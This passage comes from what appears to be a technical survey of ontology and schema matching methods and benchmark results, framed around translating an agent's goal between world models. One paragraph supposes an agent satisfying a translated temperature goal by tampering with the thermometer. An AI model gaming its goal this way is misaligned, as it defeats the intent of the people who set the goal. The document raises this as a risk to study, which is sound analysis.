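In *PRISMA*, Hellenberg, Mahling and colleagues re-implemented the method and tested it on pairs of tables in which they had scrambled every name and value, using a different code for each table. Their own matcher, also called PRISMA, looks for functional dependencies, which are rules such as "the class determines the teacher". It combines these with how often each value occurs in a column to build graphs, then compares columns using embeddings of those graphs. The table below gives F1 scores and includes, for contrast,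 EmbDI, a matcher that looks for shared values.

| Tables | Kang and Naughton, scrambled | PRISMA, scrambled | EmbDI, readable | EmbDI, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers (TPC-DI) | 0.604 | 0.667 | 0.668 | 0.066 |
| Molecules (ChEMBL) | 0.232 | 0.352 | 0.836 | 0.024 |
| Mixed (Magellan) | 0.592 | 0.694 | 0.794 | 0.244 |
| Musicians (WikiData) | 1.000 | 0.850 | 1.000 | 0.054 |

Kang and Naughton's method matched all 20 columns of the musicians table without any readable names or values, though that result comes from a single task. Scrambling made no difference to its scores or PRISMA's on these tables, while EmbDI's collapsed. On databases with a dozen or so tables each, Kang and Naughton's method averaged 0.113 and PRISMA 0.458. The comparison puts the older method at a disadvantage, because it was designed for single tables. Hellenberg and colleagues extended it to databases by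 matching every table with every other and pooling the results, which produced a great many false matches.

Both methods also use information about single columns. The version of Kang and Naughton's method that Hellenberg and colleagues tested uses each column's entropy, a measure of how varied the values are. PRISMA relies heavily on such information. When its developers removed the value frequencies and used only the graph structure, F1 was below 0.2 in most cases. The best setting used both and had an average F1 of 0.549 over all the scrambled tests.

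### Concepts known only by their distances

In *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, the psychologists Goldstone and Rogosky (2002) removed all information about individual items. They wanted to answer an objection from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, then two people with different beliefs would seem to have no concept in common. Fodor argued that it doesn't help to call their concepts merely similar, because measuring similarity requires features that both concepts share, and whether people can share anything of that kind is the original question.

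Goldstone and Rogosky reply that people only need their concepts to correspond, and that a program can find the correspondence by comparing relations inside each system. Their program, ABSURDIST ("Aligning Between Systems Using Relations Derived Inside Systems for Translation"), takes as input two tables of distances, one per system, showing how dissimilar each concept is to the others in that system.

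For each pair of concepts q and x, one from each system, ABSURDIST stores a strength C(q, x) between 0 and 1. The strengths start near 0.5, with a little random variation. In each round a strength goes up or down according to its net input:

N = αE + βR − χI

E is external evidence, such as a shared label. I is competition from other pairs that include q or x, which discourages matching one concept to several. R is the support from structure:

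R(q, x) = Σ e^(−|d(q, r) − d(x, y)|) · C(r, y) / (min(m, n) − 1)

The sum runs over every other concept r in the first system and y in the second, d is distance, and m and n are the sizes of the systems. If q is as far from r as x is from y, that supports matching q with x, but only to the extent that r and y already look like counterparts. Distances that differ by 1 count for 37% as much as equal ones, and distances that differ by 5 count for less than 1%.

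For the main test in *The Role of Roles in Translating Across Conceptual Systems*, Goldstone and Rogosky set α to 0, which left structure as the only evidence. They made the first system by placing points at random on a plane, with coordinates from 0 to 1,000, and the second by copying those points and shifting each one slightly. They tried seven amounts of this noise and six sizes of system, from 3 to 15 concepts, with 1,000 runs for each of the 42 combinations.

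With 0.3% noise, ABSURDIST matched every concept correctly in 92% of runs with 15 concepts, 74% with five, and fewer than half with three. Larger systems were easier to match, despite offering more ways to go wrong, because each concept has more distances that help identify it. Partly correct results were rare. In most of the failed runs, no pair reached the 0.55 that ABSURDIST requires for a match, so it returned no matches, which is a fairly safe way to fail when translating a goal.

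The method is sensitive to noise, however. With 0.6% noise, the success rate for 15 concepts fell from 92% to 17%, which is still far above the chance rate of less than one in a trillion. If noise is measured as a share of the 1,000-unit range, 0.6% is a shift of only about six units. The steep penalty for unequal distances may partly explain the drop.

Giving ABSURDIST one correct pair as a hint improved its matching a lot. Without a hint, it found 31% of the individual correspondences between 15-concept systems at 0.6% noise. Goldstone and Rogosky gave one correct pair a starting strength of 1. If this had fixed only that pair, the score would have risen to at most (0.31 × 14 + 1)/15, or 35.6%. The actual gain was much larger, because a correct pair makes its neighbours easier to match, and those help others in turn. The gain beyond the hinted pair generally grew with the size of the system.

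They also tried replacing certainty about one concept with weak evidence about every concept. With ten concepts per system, they compared matching by structure alone, by the points' absolute positions alone, and by both weighted equally. Structure alone did better than position alone, and the combination did best.

These are artificial systems in which the second is a noisy copy of the first, so every concept has a true counterpart. In two small constructed examples where some concepts had no counterpart, ABSURDIST correctly found three concepts hidden among seven and correctly left one concept on each side unmatched. Researchers have since tried similar methods on databases, human concepts and the vectors inside neural networks. *A graph matching algorithm and its application to conceptual system translation* (Feng, Goldstone and Menkov, 2005) extended ABSURDIST to several kinds of relation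 at once, and *Inducing Relatedness Graphs for Data Integration* (Engle, Feng and Goldstone) used it to match database schemas.

### When two alignments fit equally well

Matching by structure could not tell the track and chair columns apart because each determines the other, so swapping them leaves every measurement the same. A similar tie could be much worse when translating a goal between world models.

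Suppose the old model contains four papers. Papers 1 and 2 are linked to Acceptance, and papers 3 and 4 are linked to Rejection. The new model has no labels. It contains papers p and q linked to a node X, and papers r and s linked to a node Y. X could match either Acceptance or Rejection, with Y matching the other, and every link would be preserved. In each case there are two ways to match the papers linked to X and two ways to match those linked to Y, so eight alignments fit perfectly.

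More computation doesn't help. If similarity flooding starts with equal values, Acceptance–X and Acceptance–Y stay equal in every round because they have the same neighbours with the same scores. ABSURDIST starts with random variation, so it would probably drift towards one of the eight alignments and give it a high strength, but which one would depend only on the random starting values.

The funder's bill is 2 under either reading of X, so a mistake would not show in the total. But an agent that used the wrong reading would try to get papers rejected.

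One seed correspondence settles this. If someone tells the matcher that Acceptance corresponds to X, four alignments remain, because papers 1 and 2 can match p and q in either order, and the other two papers can also be matched in either order. Under all four, the funder pays for p and q, so it needs no further hints. A seed about a single paper, such as "paper 1 is p", would also work, since it implies that X is Acceptance.

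Two concepts are truly tied only if swapping them leaves the whole system looking the same. Having the same set of distances to other concepts is not enough. Goldstone and Rogosky built a five-concept system in which two concepts each had distances of 187, 278, 333 and 400 to the others. ABSURDIST still told them apart every time, because the concepts at those distances were different and had different relations of their own.

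Real conferences usually reject more papers than they accept, which would break the tie between X and Y. But the matcher would then be identifying rejection as "the decision with more papers". If the new model described a workshop that accepted nearly everything, the matcher would swap the two decisions, and there would be no tie to indicate that the match was uncertain.

Ties also occur in practical tests, where they can inflate scores. Hellenberg and colleagues used public tables in which each column's correct match was the column in the same position in the other table. When several matches were equally good, PRISMA and one of its competitors tended to choose the column in the same position and were right by luck. Their scores fell once the columns were shuffled.

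### A public test on facts without labels

The OAEI's Pharmacogenomics track comes closer to the problem of matching without names. Pharmacogenomics studies how genes affect people's response to drugs. The items to match are facts that each connect several things, such as drugs and genetic factors. RDF, the Semantic Web's data format, only allows relations between two things, so each fact becomes an abstract node linked to its components. These nodes seldom have labels, and matchers can identify the fact each one represents only from its neighbours. According to Pour and colleagues, matchers also have to distinguish five relations: equivalent, broader, narrower, close and related.

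No system completed the three tasks in 2025. The OAEI results page reports that LSMatch, its multilingual version and TIM stopped with runtime errors. LogMap ran but matched none of the facts. Some of its versions matched components such as drugs, which was outside the task.

The organisers then changed the data to find out why. Every version of LogMap produced matches once they added labels to the facts. LogMap's output stayed the same when they kept the labels and altered the neighbours. They concluded that LogMap appears to rely on labels alone here. This fits its low recall in the multilingual tests.

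Matcha, the best matcher on the Anatomy track, ran out of memory on all three tasks. On samples with only two facts to match, it found matches without labels, and changing the neighbours sometimes changed its output. Each fact has a pair of symmetric links to its components, one in each direction. Removing one of the two links made the match disappear, but removing both links for one of the facts did not. It is hard to see why less evidence should give a better result, so Matcha may have been responding to some detail of the format.

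The track therefore produced no score for structural matching on unlabelled facts. Because the matchers failed through runtime errors and a lack of memory, the results are little evidence of whether the neighbours contain enough information to find matches. The failures do show that matchers with good results elsewhere are not ready for this task, even though the two sides share a data format and describe the same field of medicine.

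Memory is a serious obstacle for structural methods because they store a value for every candidate pair. ABSURDIST also compares each pair with nearly every other pair in every round. That is about 44,000 comparisons per round for two systems of 15 concepts, and about a trillion for two systems of 1,000. Feng and colleagues reduced the computation by exploiting the fact that most concepts in a large graph aren't directly linked to each other. A matcher can also use names to discard most pairs before comparing structure.

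### Two world models with no shared vocabulary

Structure alone can sometimes match two systems that share no words, as the scrambled columns and ABSURDIST's points show. Whether this could work for an agent's world models depends largely on how similar their structures are. Hellenberg and colleagues compared databases that held the same kind of content but divided it into tables differently. On scrambled data, PRISMA's F1 was 0.572 when both sides used the same division and 0.344 when they didn't. Using different samples of the records made little difference by comparison.

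That is discouraging for translating goals, because an agent replaces its world model to get a different and better structure. Matching would be easy where the two models agree but hard where the old model was wrong. The goal in de Blanc's example depends on a part the old model got wrong, the classical atoms, which the quantum model replaces rather than shifting by 0.6%.

Even a perfect structural match shows only that two concepts have the same role in their own systems. Goldstone and Rogosky acknowledge that ABSURDIST can match one person's mushroom concept with another's without showing what either concept refers to in the world. A goal about the environment also needs its concepts to be connected to the things they refer to.

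Structural matching would probably be more useful to an agent for extending a few known correspondences, and it could also help show where the agent needs another. If several alignments fit about equally well, the agent could compute the utility of its plans under each. If the utilities are the same, the ambiguity is harmless, as with the order of papers p and q. If they differ, as they do depending on whether X means acceptance, the agent needs another known correspondence before it acts. If there are no shared names to provide one, it could look for particular objects or events that appear in both models.

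## Matching by shared instances

If two ontologies describe some of the same things, a matcher can compare their classes by checking which of those things fall under each. This is called extensional matching, because the things that fall under a class are its extension. Two classes with nearly the same extension probably correspond, even if their names and their positions in their hierarchies differ.

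### Measuring the overlap

The usual measure is the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of things that fall under both classes divided by the number that fall under at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It is 0 if the classes have no members in common and 1 if they have exactly the same members.

Suppose the conference entered 100 papers in both its systems before it retired ontology A. In B, 20 of these papers have final acceptance, 10 have conditional acceptance and 70 are rejected. In A, AcceptedPaper contains all 20 papers with final acceptance and nine of the 10 with conditional acceptance, for a total of 29.

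| Candidate in B | Papers | Also under AcceptedPaper | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 100 | 29 | 29/100 = 0.29 |
| Paper with a final acceptance | 20 | 20 | 20/29 = 0.69 |
| Paper with any acceptance | 30 | 29 | 29/30 = 0.97 |

The staff who kept A's records counted nine of the ten conditional acceptances under AcceptedPaper, which suggests that the category includes them. But this overlap is evidence of how the staff used the category, and the funder may have meant something else by it. The tenth paper could be a clerical error or an exception that nobody wrote down.

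Overlap also shows that AcceptedPaper in ontology C is a false friend. Of the 100 submissions that passed C's format check, only 25 got into the programme, so the two AcceptedPaper classes have a Jaccard coefficient of 0.25.

A low Jaccard score doesn't show whether one class is narrower than the other or the two are barely related. *Learning to Map between Ontologies on the Semantic Web* (Doan, Madhavan and colleagues, 2002) therefore estimates four probabilities for each pair of classes: that a random thing falls under both, only the first, only the second, or neither. Users can compute whatever measure they need from these. For instance, to find the most specific class B that includes all of A, they can score each B as P(A | B) if P(B | A) = 1, and 0 otherwise. On this measure, Paper still scores 0.29 as a parent of AcceptedPaper, but "Paper with a final acceptance" scores 0 because nine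 AcceptedPapers fall outside it.

### GLUE, for ontologies with no instances in common

Two ontologies often describe the same sort of thing without sharing a single individual. Cornell University and the University of Washington both publish course catalogues, for example, but they teach different courses. GLUE, the matcher that Doan and colleagues built, estimates the overlap by training classifiers, which are programs that learn from examples to recognise members of a class. For a class A in the first ontology and a class B in the second, it works as follows:

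1. Train a classifier to recognise A, using the first ontology's instances of A as positive examples and its other instances as negative ones.
2. Apply this classifier to the second ontology's instances, which already have labels for B, and count how many fall under both classes, only one, or neither.
3. Swap the ontologies and repeat.
4. Add the two sets of counts and divide by the total number of instances.

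Suppose A holds last year's 40 papers, B holds this year's 60, and every paper comes with its reviews. A classifier could learn from the wording of the reviews which papers were accepted. The counts might be:

| Papers | Both | Only AcceptedPaper | Only "any acceptance" | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's, in A | 8 | 2 | 2 | 28 |
| This year's, in B | 18 | 4 | 2 | 36 |
| Total | 26 | 6 | 4 | 64 |

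The estimated Jaccard coefficient is 26/(26 + 6 + 4), or 0.72, although no paper appears in both systems. The estimate assumes that each year's papers are a representative sample and that the classifiers work on the other year's papers. If reviewers became much more polite this year, the classifier would label too many papers as accepted.

GLUE has two classifiers for each class. One uses the frequencies of words in an instance's text, and the other uses the instance's full name, including the names of the classes above it. GLUE averages their predictions with weights that Doan and colleagues set by hand. It then adjusts the matches using general rules, such as "two classes probably match if their children match", and domain-specific rules, such as "a class above the match for Professor is unlikely to match AssistantProfessor".

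Doan and colleagues tested GLUE on two pairs of course catalogues and on the company directories of Yahoo and The Standard. They removed classes with fewer than five instances and instances with very little text, which left an average of 30 to 90 instances per lowest-level class. GLUE found between 66% and 97% of the correspondences they had identified by hand. The text classifier alone found 52–83%, so a good part of the accuracy came from the other components, especially the rules. The rules raised accuracy by 3 to 18 percentage points in five of the six tests and lowered it by 2 in the other.

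These accuracy figures only cover classes that have a counterpart. GLUE picks a best match for every class, even Cornell's School of Hotel Administration, which has no equivalent at Washington. Wrong matches for such classes don't lower the accuracy. Some of the remaining errors came from descriptions as empty as "3 credits". Others came from matches that are ambiguous even to people, such as whether "networking and communication devices" should match "communication equipment" or "computer networks".

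### PARIS, which matches individuals, relations and classes together

Even when two ontologies share individuals, the matcher has to recognise them, since one may list an author as "J. Kim" and the other as "Jiwoo Kim". *PARIS* (Suchanek, Abiteboul and Senellart, 2011) infers which individuals are the same from the facts they share, giving more weight to distinctive facts. A shared email address is stronger evidence than a shared country, because an email address nearly always belongs to one person.

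They measure how distinctive a relation r is by its inverse functionality, which is the number of different values it takes divided by the number of statements that use it:

fun⁻¹(r) = (different values of r) / (statements using r)

The probability that x in one ontology and x′ in the other are the same individual is then

Pr(x ≡ x′) = 1 − ∏ [1 − fun⁻¹(r) × Pr(y ≡ y′)]

The product runs over all pairs of statements in which x has value y for relation r and x′ has value y′ for the same relation. Each factor is the chance that the pair fails to identify the individual, so one very distinctive shared fact is enough to bring the product close to zero.

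Suppose there are 1,000 authors, each with one email address and one country. There are 980 different addresses and 40 countries, so the inverse functionality is 0.98 for addresses and 0.04 for countries. If two records have the same address and the same country, the probability is

1 − (1 − 0.98) × (1 − 0.04) = 1 − 0.02 × 0.96 ≈ 0.981

If they share only the country, the probability is 0.04. The equation treats facts as independent, though Suchanek and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't. If time zone and first language were as common as country, sharing all three would raise the probability to about 0.12, even though someone's country largely predicts the other two.

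The example so far assumes that both ontologies use the same relations. If one has "email" and the other has "contact", PARIS starts with a probability of 0.10 that either relation includes the other. A shared address is then much weaker evidence. The full equation has a factor for each direction, so the two authors match with a probability of only 1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.98)², or about 0.19. Once PARIS has many such tentative matches, it checks how often matched people have the same value for "email" and "contact". If they nearly always do, the probability that the relations match rises towards 1, which strengthens the matches between people in the next round. PARIS repeats the two steps until the best matches stop changing. Finally, it estimates how far each class falls under another from the share of the first class's members that have a match in the second.

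### How well PARIS worked

Suchanek and colleagues ran PARIS on two small OAEI tests, for which they renamed the classes and relations so that the two sides had none in common. They also matched YAGO, a large knowledge graph built from Wikipedia, with DBpedia, another graph built from Wikipedia, and with the Internet Movie Database (IMDb). The scores for individuals were:

| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
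|---|---|---|---|
| People (OAEI) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Restaurants (OAEI) | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| YAGO–DBpedia | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| YAGO–IMDb | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The IMDb test is the most informative because its two sides come from different sources. Matching individuals by their labels alone gave an F1 of 0.82. PARIS reached 0.79 after one round and 0.91 after two, which suggests that matching the relations helped match the individuals. All the relation matches it proposed were correct, and it found 80% of the relation matches in the reference.

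Even here, PARIS needed the two sides to share some identical strings or numbers to get started. In these tests it counted two strings as the same only if they were identical, so it missed that *Sugata Sanshirô* and *Sanshiro Sugata* are the same film. Small differences did more damage in a version that also used evidence against a match. On the restaurants this version rejected every pair, largely because phone numbers had the form "213/467-1108" on one side and "213-467-1108" on the other. Ignoring punctuation raised precision to 1.00, but recall was only 0.70.

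PARIS would not find the correspondence the funder needs. Suchanek and colleagues note that it can't match a relation such as "won award" with an ontology that represents each award as an event linked to a winner and a year. PARIS compares only named classes, so it could place AcceptedPaper under Paper but couldn't build the expression "Paper with a hasDecision link to an Acceptance". The 0.97 in the conference example could be calculated only because somebody had already proposed that expression.

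### The Knowledge Graph track

The OAEI's Knowledge Graph track sets a similar task, matching individuals, classes and properties in knowledge graphs made from fan wikis. It has five pairs of graphs, about the Marvel, Star Trek and Star Wars stories. OAEI (2026) offers the track again this year, but the latest scores, from the OAEI results page for 2025, are:

| Matcher | Classes, F1 | Properties, F1 | Individuals, F1 | Overall F1 |
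|---|---|---|---|---|
| DogMa | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| TIM | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Same main or alternative label | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Same main label | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| LogMap | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The better label baseline scores only 0.06 below DogMa, presumably because fans on different wikis use the same name for a character. The overall score also mostly measures how well a system matches individuals. DogMa returned an average of 5,849 correspondences between individuals per task, compared with 24 between classes and 79 between properties.

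TIM's method is closer to that of PARIS. *TIM Results for OAEI 2025* (Becker, Ngonga Ngomo and Sherif, 2025) describes it as creating new matches from existing ones and their connections in the graph. TIM's largest gains over the baselines are on classes and properties, where matched individuals should help most, though the track doesn't separately test whether they explain the gains. DogMa's score is weaker evidence for matching by shared instances. According to *DogMa results for OAEI 2025* (Kardos, Vass and colleagues, 2025), the system uses a language model to summarise each entity's description and relations as text, then uses one to select a match from retrieved candidates.

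The reference alignment for individuals comes from links that fans placed between wikis. Pour and colleagues explain that the organisers kept only links from sections with "link" in the heading, and dropped any page that linked to several pages on the other wiki or shared its target with another page. Experts matched the classes and properties. The reference is partial, so the scores leave out proposed matches between entities it doesn't cover.

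### When the overlap misleads

Classes or relations can coincide in the data and still differ in meaning. PARIS matched place of burial with place of death, because people are often buried in the town where they died. Suchanek and colleagues counted this as an error and report that most of the wrong relation matches between YAGO and DBpedia were of this kind.

Suppose every paper the conference has accepted so far has also been presented. The classes PresentedPaper and AcceptedPaper then have a Jaccard coefficient of 1. The difference appears only when an author of an accepted paper misses the conference, and by then the funder may already have a rule that pays for presentations. A larger sample reduces this risk slowly. Two classes that differ on 3% of papers have about a 5% chance of agreeing on every paper in a random sample of 100.

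Real samples are seldom random, which causes a different kind of error. PARIS estimated that 12% of the people convicted of murder in Utah were soccer players, and Suchanek and colleagues attribute such results to biases in which people the ontologies include. It also placed "People from Central Java" under "actor", because YAGO mostly covers famous people and many of them have appeared in a film or documentary listed in IMDb. Of the YAGO classes that PARIS placed under IMDb classes, only 28% were placed correctly, even though it matched individuals in the same test with 94% precision. Good matches between individuals therefore don't guarantee good matches between classes.

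Sparse data is a simpler problem. A class with two or three members can overlap with another by accident, and an empty class has no members to compare. Individuals with few facts are also harder to match. When only individuals with more than 10 facts in DBpedia were counted, the precision of PARIS rose from 0.90 to 0.97 and its recall from 0.73 to 0.85.

The method also fails if the two ontologies have no kind of thing in common. GLUE doesn't need shared individuals, but it does need both ontologies to describe similar things in similar words. De Blanc's classical atoms, for instance, have no counterparts in the quantum model that could be included in the overlap.

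### Running two world models on the same observations

An agent might get around this by comparing what its two models infer from the same observations. If it keeps the old model after adopting the new one, it can run both on each camera image or document it receives. Each observation then takes the place of a shared individual. Researchers compare neural networks in much the same way, by recording how two networks respond to the same inputs.

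The calculation doesn't use class names, so this method could work for a new model without labels. The structural example left a tie over whether the unlabelled node X meant acceptance or rejection. Suppose the agent reads 100 decision letters, and the old model classifies 30 as acceptances. The new model activates X for 29 of those and one other letter, and activates Y for the remaining 70. X then has a Jaccard coefficient of 29/31 (0.94) with Acceptance, while Y has 1/99 (0.01), which resolves the tie without anyone supplying a seed correspondence.

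The agent has some advantages over GLUE and PARIS. It already knows that both models are describing the same letter, and it doesn't need to train a classifier for Acceptance because the old model can classify the letters. But this method requires both models to accept the same inputs, and the agent inherits the old model's mistakes. When the models disagree about a letter, the overlap alone can't show whether the new model has corrected an error or X means something slightly different from acceptance.

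The coincidence problem is also more serious for an agent. Suppose its goal is to keep a room at 20 degrees, and it has only seen the room with a working thermometer. Its new model has one quantity for the room's temperature and another for the thermometer's reading, and both agree with the old model's "temperature" on every observation so far. If the agent matches its goal to the reading, it could satisfy the translated goal by tampering with the thermometer, which would create the first case in which the two quantities differ.

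Before choosing a match, the agent could look for observations that distinguish the candidates, such as a room with a faulty thermometer. This would help only if the old model could recognise the fault. Otherwise its "temperature" would follow the faulty reading, and the overlap would favour the wrong match.

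## Choosing among competing correspondences

A matcher scores candidate pairs by their names, structure and shared instances, and the best-scoring pair often differs between these measures. To produce an alignment, the matcher has to combine the scores, discard weak pairs and handle cases where two entities match the same third entity.

### Combining the scores

The simplest way to combine scores is a weighted sum. If sᵢ(x, y) is the similarity of x and y according to signal i, and wᵢ is that signal's weight, then

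score(x, y) = Σ wᵢ · sᵢ(x, y)

*Open Ontologies* (Rovai, 2026) weights six signals: names at 0.25, shared properties at 0.20, parents, instances and logical restrictions at 0.15 each, and neighbours at 0.10.

A weighted sum penalises classes with missing data, a problem that Agent-OM reduces by using ranks. Rovai's matcher instead uses the name similarity alone, multiplied by 0.85, when every other signal is zero. Under this rule, as stated in the preprint, extra evidence for a match can roughly halve the score. Two classes with a name similarity of 0.9 and nothing else in common score 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77. If they also have identical parents, the rule no longer applies and they score 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 1, or about 0.38.

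Another option is to run several matchers and combine their results by vote. In *OntoAligner-Ensemble*, Babaei Giglou, Auer and colleagues (2026) combined a string matcher, a matcher that learns from graph structure, and three that use small language models. One ensemble kept pairs that at least three of the five matchers proposed. Another kept pairs that at least two of the three language models proposed. On five of eight tasks, one of the ensembles had the best or joint-best F1. On Anatomy, the language models scored between 0.881 and 0.888 separately and 0.916 by vote, below Matcha's 0.941. Some of the gains depend on very few pairs. On a task matching fish and zooplankton ontologies, which has only 15 correct pairs, removing one wrong pair raised the score from 0.933 to 0.965.

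Voting works when matchers make different mistakes. *Improving Interoperability among Defence and National Security Ontologies* (2026) reports that matchers produced very different alignments for a new set of defence ontologies. The researchers used agreement between families of matchers to build a provisional reference alignment, and checked part of it by hand. But matchers can agree on an error. On the OAEI's Circular Economy track, which covers recycling, materials and bio-based products, the organisers found that when identical names led to a wrong pair, all or most of the matchers had proposed it. A vote would therefore probably not have caught the false friend AcceptedPaper in ontology C.

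### One partner each

Matchers often limit each entity to one match, since a single ontology seldom contains several classes for exactly the same thing. The obvious method is a greedy one that takes the highest-scoring pair, removes both entities from the table, and repeats.

Suppose the publisher of the conference proceedings has an ontology D. In D, a Paper is anything sent to the conference, an Article is a paper in the proceedings, and a Report is a reviewer's assessment. A matcher compares these with three classes from A:

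| | Paper | Article | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| AcceptedPaper | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Review | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The greedy method starts with AcceptedPaper–Paper, which scores 0.90 because the names share a word. It then takes Review–Report at 0.60, which leaves Submission with Article at 0.20, for a total of 1.70. Optimal assignment chooses the set of pairs with the highest total, which here is Submission–Paper (0.70), AcceptedPaper–Article (0.80) and Review–Report (0.60). The total is 2.10, and all three pairs are correct. AcceptedPaper scores 0.10 less than under the greedy method, but Submission scores 0.50 more.

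A person can check all six possible assignments of three classes, but there are more than 10¹⁸ possible assignments of 20 classes. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method from operations research, finds the assignment with the best total score without listing them all. The number of steps it takes grows with the cube of the number of classes.

A threshold wouldn't fix the greedy result. With a cut-off of 0.5, the matcher would drop Submission–Article and keep AcceptedPaper–Paper, and the funder would pay for every submission. Optimal assignment can also fail: if Submission–Paper had scored 0.25, the correct assignment would have totalled 1.65, less than the greedy one. Whether AcceptedPaper gets the right partner can therefore depend on the score of a class that isn't in the funder's rule.

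### Stable matching on the Anatomy track

A matching is stable if no two entities score higher with each other than with their own partners. The optimal assignment above is unstable, because AcceptedPaper and Paper score 0.90 together, more than either scores with its partner. The greedy result is stable. Rovai uses "stable matching" for a simple version in which the matcher sorts the pairs by score and keeps only the best partner for each class in both ontologies.

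In Rovai's test on Anatomy, this rule raised F1 from 0.728 to 0.832. It cut the number of pairs the matcher returned from 1,590 to about 1,150 and raised precision from 0.711 to 0.96. Judging by these figures, only about 20 of the roughly 440 removed pairs were correct.

Rovai tried five weight settings with stable matching, including one that used only names and one that gave names no weight, and F1 varied by less than 0.004. The weights made little difference because most Anatomy classes have no properties, instances or restrictions that the matcher can compare. The structural signals are therefore zero, and the matcher falls back on names whatever the weights are. This makes the result weak evidence about how to weigh signals in richer ontologies, where Rovai acknowledges that weights may matter.

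This preprint has a single author, Rovai, who ran the tests himself and had not yet entered the official campaign. Some of his claims go further than his evidence. He credits the matching rule with raising F1 from 0.182 to 0.832, but he also introduced the 0.85 penalty and a stricter filter on names between those two results. The comparison that changes only the matching rule supports a gain of about 0.10. On the Conference track, where designers model the same things in different ways, the same method reached an F1 of 0.438, with a recall of 0.32.

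The one-partner rule suits Anatomy because the reference alignment pairs most classes one to one, but it doesn't suit ontologies that divide the same concept more or less finely. If AcceptedPaper covered both final and conditional acceptances, and ontology B had a separate class for each, the rule would match AcceptedPaper to only one of them. The funder would then pay for only some of the accepted papers, even though every correspondence in the alignment looked reasonable.

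### Setting a threshold

A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. Rovai's results on Anatomy, with stable matching, show the exchange. The numbers of right and wrong pairs are approximate, worked out from the published precision:

| Threshold | Right pairs kept | Wrong pairs kept | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1,229 | 683 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
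| 0.75 | 1,210 | 264 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 0.80 | 1,109 | 45 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 0.85 | 1,044 | 25 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

F1 is highest at a threshold of 0.80. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would remove about 20 wrong pairs and 65 correct ones. A library might reject that tradeoff, but someone translating a goal might accept it if a wrong correspondence could make an agent pursue the wrong thing and a missing one would only make it stop and ask.

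The best threshold also varies between matchers and tasks. In the Circular Economy results that Pour and colleagues report, LogMap did best when the organisers kept every pair it returned, down to its lowest score of 0.5, while Matcha did best with a threshold of 0.9306. The organisers found both values by consulting the reference alignment, which nobody has when matching two ontologies for the first time.

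### High scores on wrong pairs

Filtering pairs by a score threshold assumes that higher-scoring pairs are more likely to be correct. On Circular Economy, however, every pair to which Matcha gave its top score was wrong. Its correct pairs all scored lower, though none scored below 0.9306.

Low scores were still a good sign that a pair was wrong. Matcha returned 39 right pairs and 222 wrong ones, and a threshold of 0.9 removed 176 of the wrong pairs and none of the right ones, which raised F1 from 0.255 to 0.60. However, the highest score was not a sign that a pair was right. Identical names with different meanings may explain the wrong pairs that received the highest score, though the organisers describe these errors only as surprising.

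These are failures of calibration. A matcher's scores are calibrated if 80% of the pairs it scores at 0.8 are correct, 90% of those at 0.9, and so on. To check this, a researcher groups the pairs by score and counts the correct ones in each group, which again requires a reference alignment. Many matchers aren't designed to produce calibrated scores. On the Conference track, five of the seven entrants gave every correspondence a score of 1.0.

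Matchers have gained little by varying their scores. The Conference organisers compare the scores with a version of the reference alignment that weights each correspondence by the share of people who agreed with it. Matcha, which varies its scores, came first with an F1 of 0.69. But LogMap, which also varies them, got 0.66, while four of the five matchers that always give 1.0 got 0.67.

### Keeping more than one mapping

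A matcher can keep several candidate alignments instead of choosing one. Dong, Halevy and Yu (2007), in *Data Integration with Uncertainty*, define a probabilistic mapping as a set of candidate mappings with probabilities that add up to 1. They distinguish a "by-table" reading, in which a single unknown candidate is correct for the whole table, from a "by-tuple" reading, in which the correct candidate can differ from one record to the next.

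Suppose this year's conference has 10 papers with final acceptance and 5 with conditional acceptance. There is a probability of 0.4 that conditional acceptances count as AcceptedPapers. If one answer holds for the whole table, the funder owes 15 with probability 0.4 and 10 with probability 0.6. If the answer varies by record, each conditional paper has its own 0.4 chance of counting. The possible payments then have these probabilities:

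| Payment | Whole table | Record by record |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.600 | 0.078 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.259 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.346 |
| 13 | 0 | 0.230 |
| 14 | 0 | 0.077 |
| 15 | 0.400 | 0.010 |

The expected payment is 12 in both cases, since 10 + 5 × 0.4 = 12. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that expectation, differs a lot:

- whole table: 0.6 × (10 − 12)² + 0.4 × (15 − 12)² = 6
- record by record: 5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 1.2

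A funder who sets aside 13 will run short 40% of the time in the first case and about 9% in the second. The gap grows with the number of papers. With 500 conditional acceptances, the standard deviation is about 245 for the whole table and 11 record by record.

The right reading depends on where the uncertainty comes from. If the funder had one definition in mind and nobody wrote it down, the whole-table reading applies. If the staff decided each conditional acceptance on its merits, as they may have done when they counted nine out of ten, the record-by-record reading is closer. An agent unsure what its goal means is usually in the first situation, where one unanswered question affects every case. If it treated the cases as independent, it would expect its mistakes to average out, when they would all go the same way.

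The whole-table reading is also easier to compute. A program answers the query once under each candidate mapping and adds up the probabilities of the mappings that give the same answer. If each record can follow a different mapping, two candidate mappings and five uncertain records give 32 combinations, and 20 records give over a million. Simple totals like this one can be computed with shortcuts, but Dong and colleagues proved that the general problem is intractable for large tables.

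Both readings need probabilities, and a matcher's scores are a poor source of them unless they are calibrated. Interpreting Matcha's top weight on Circular Economy as a probability of 1 would have meant treating the wrong mappings as certain. The probabilities also cover only the listed candidates, so a correct mapping missing from the list has a probability of zero. Still, an agent that maximises expected utility could average over candidate mappings much as it averages over outcomes, which it can't do once a matcher has discarded all but one.

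### Asking a person

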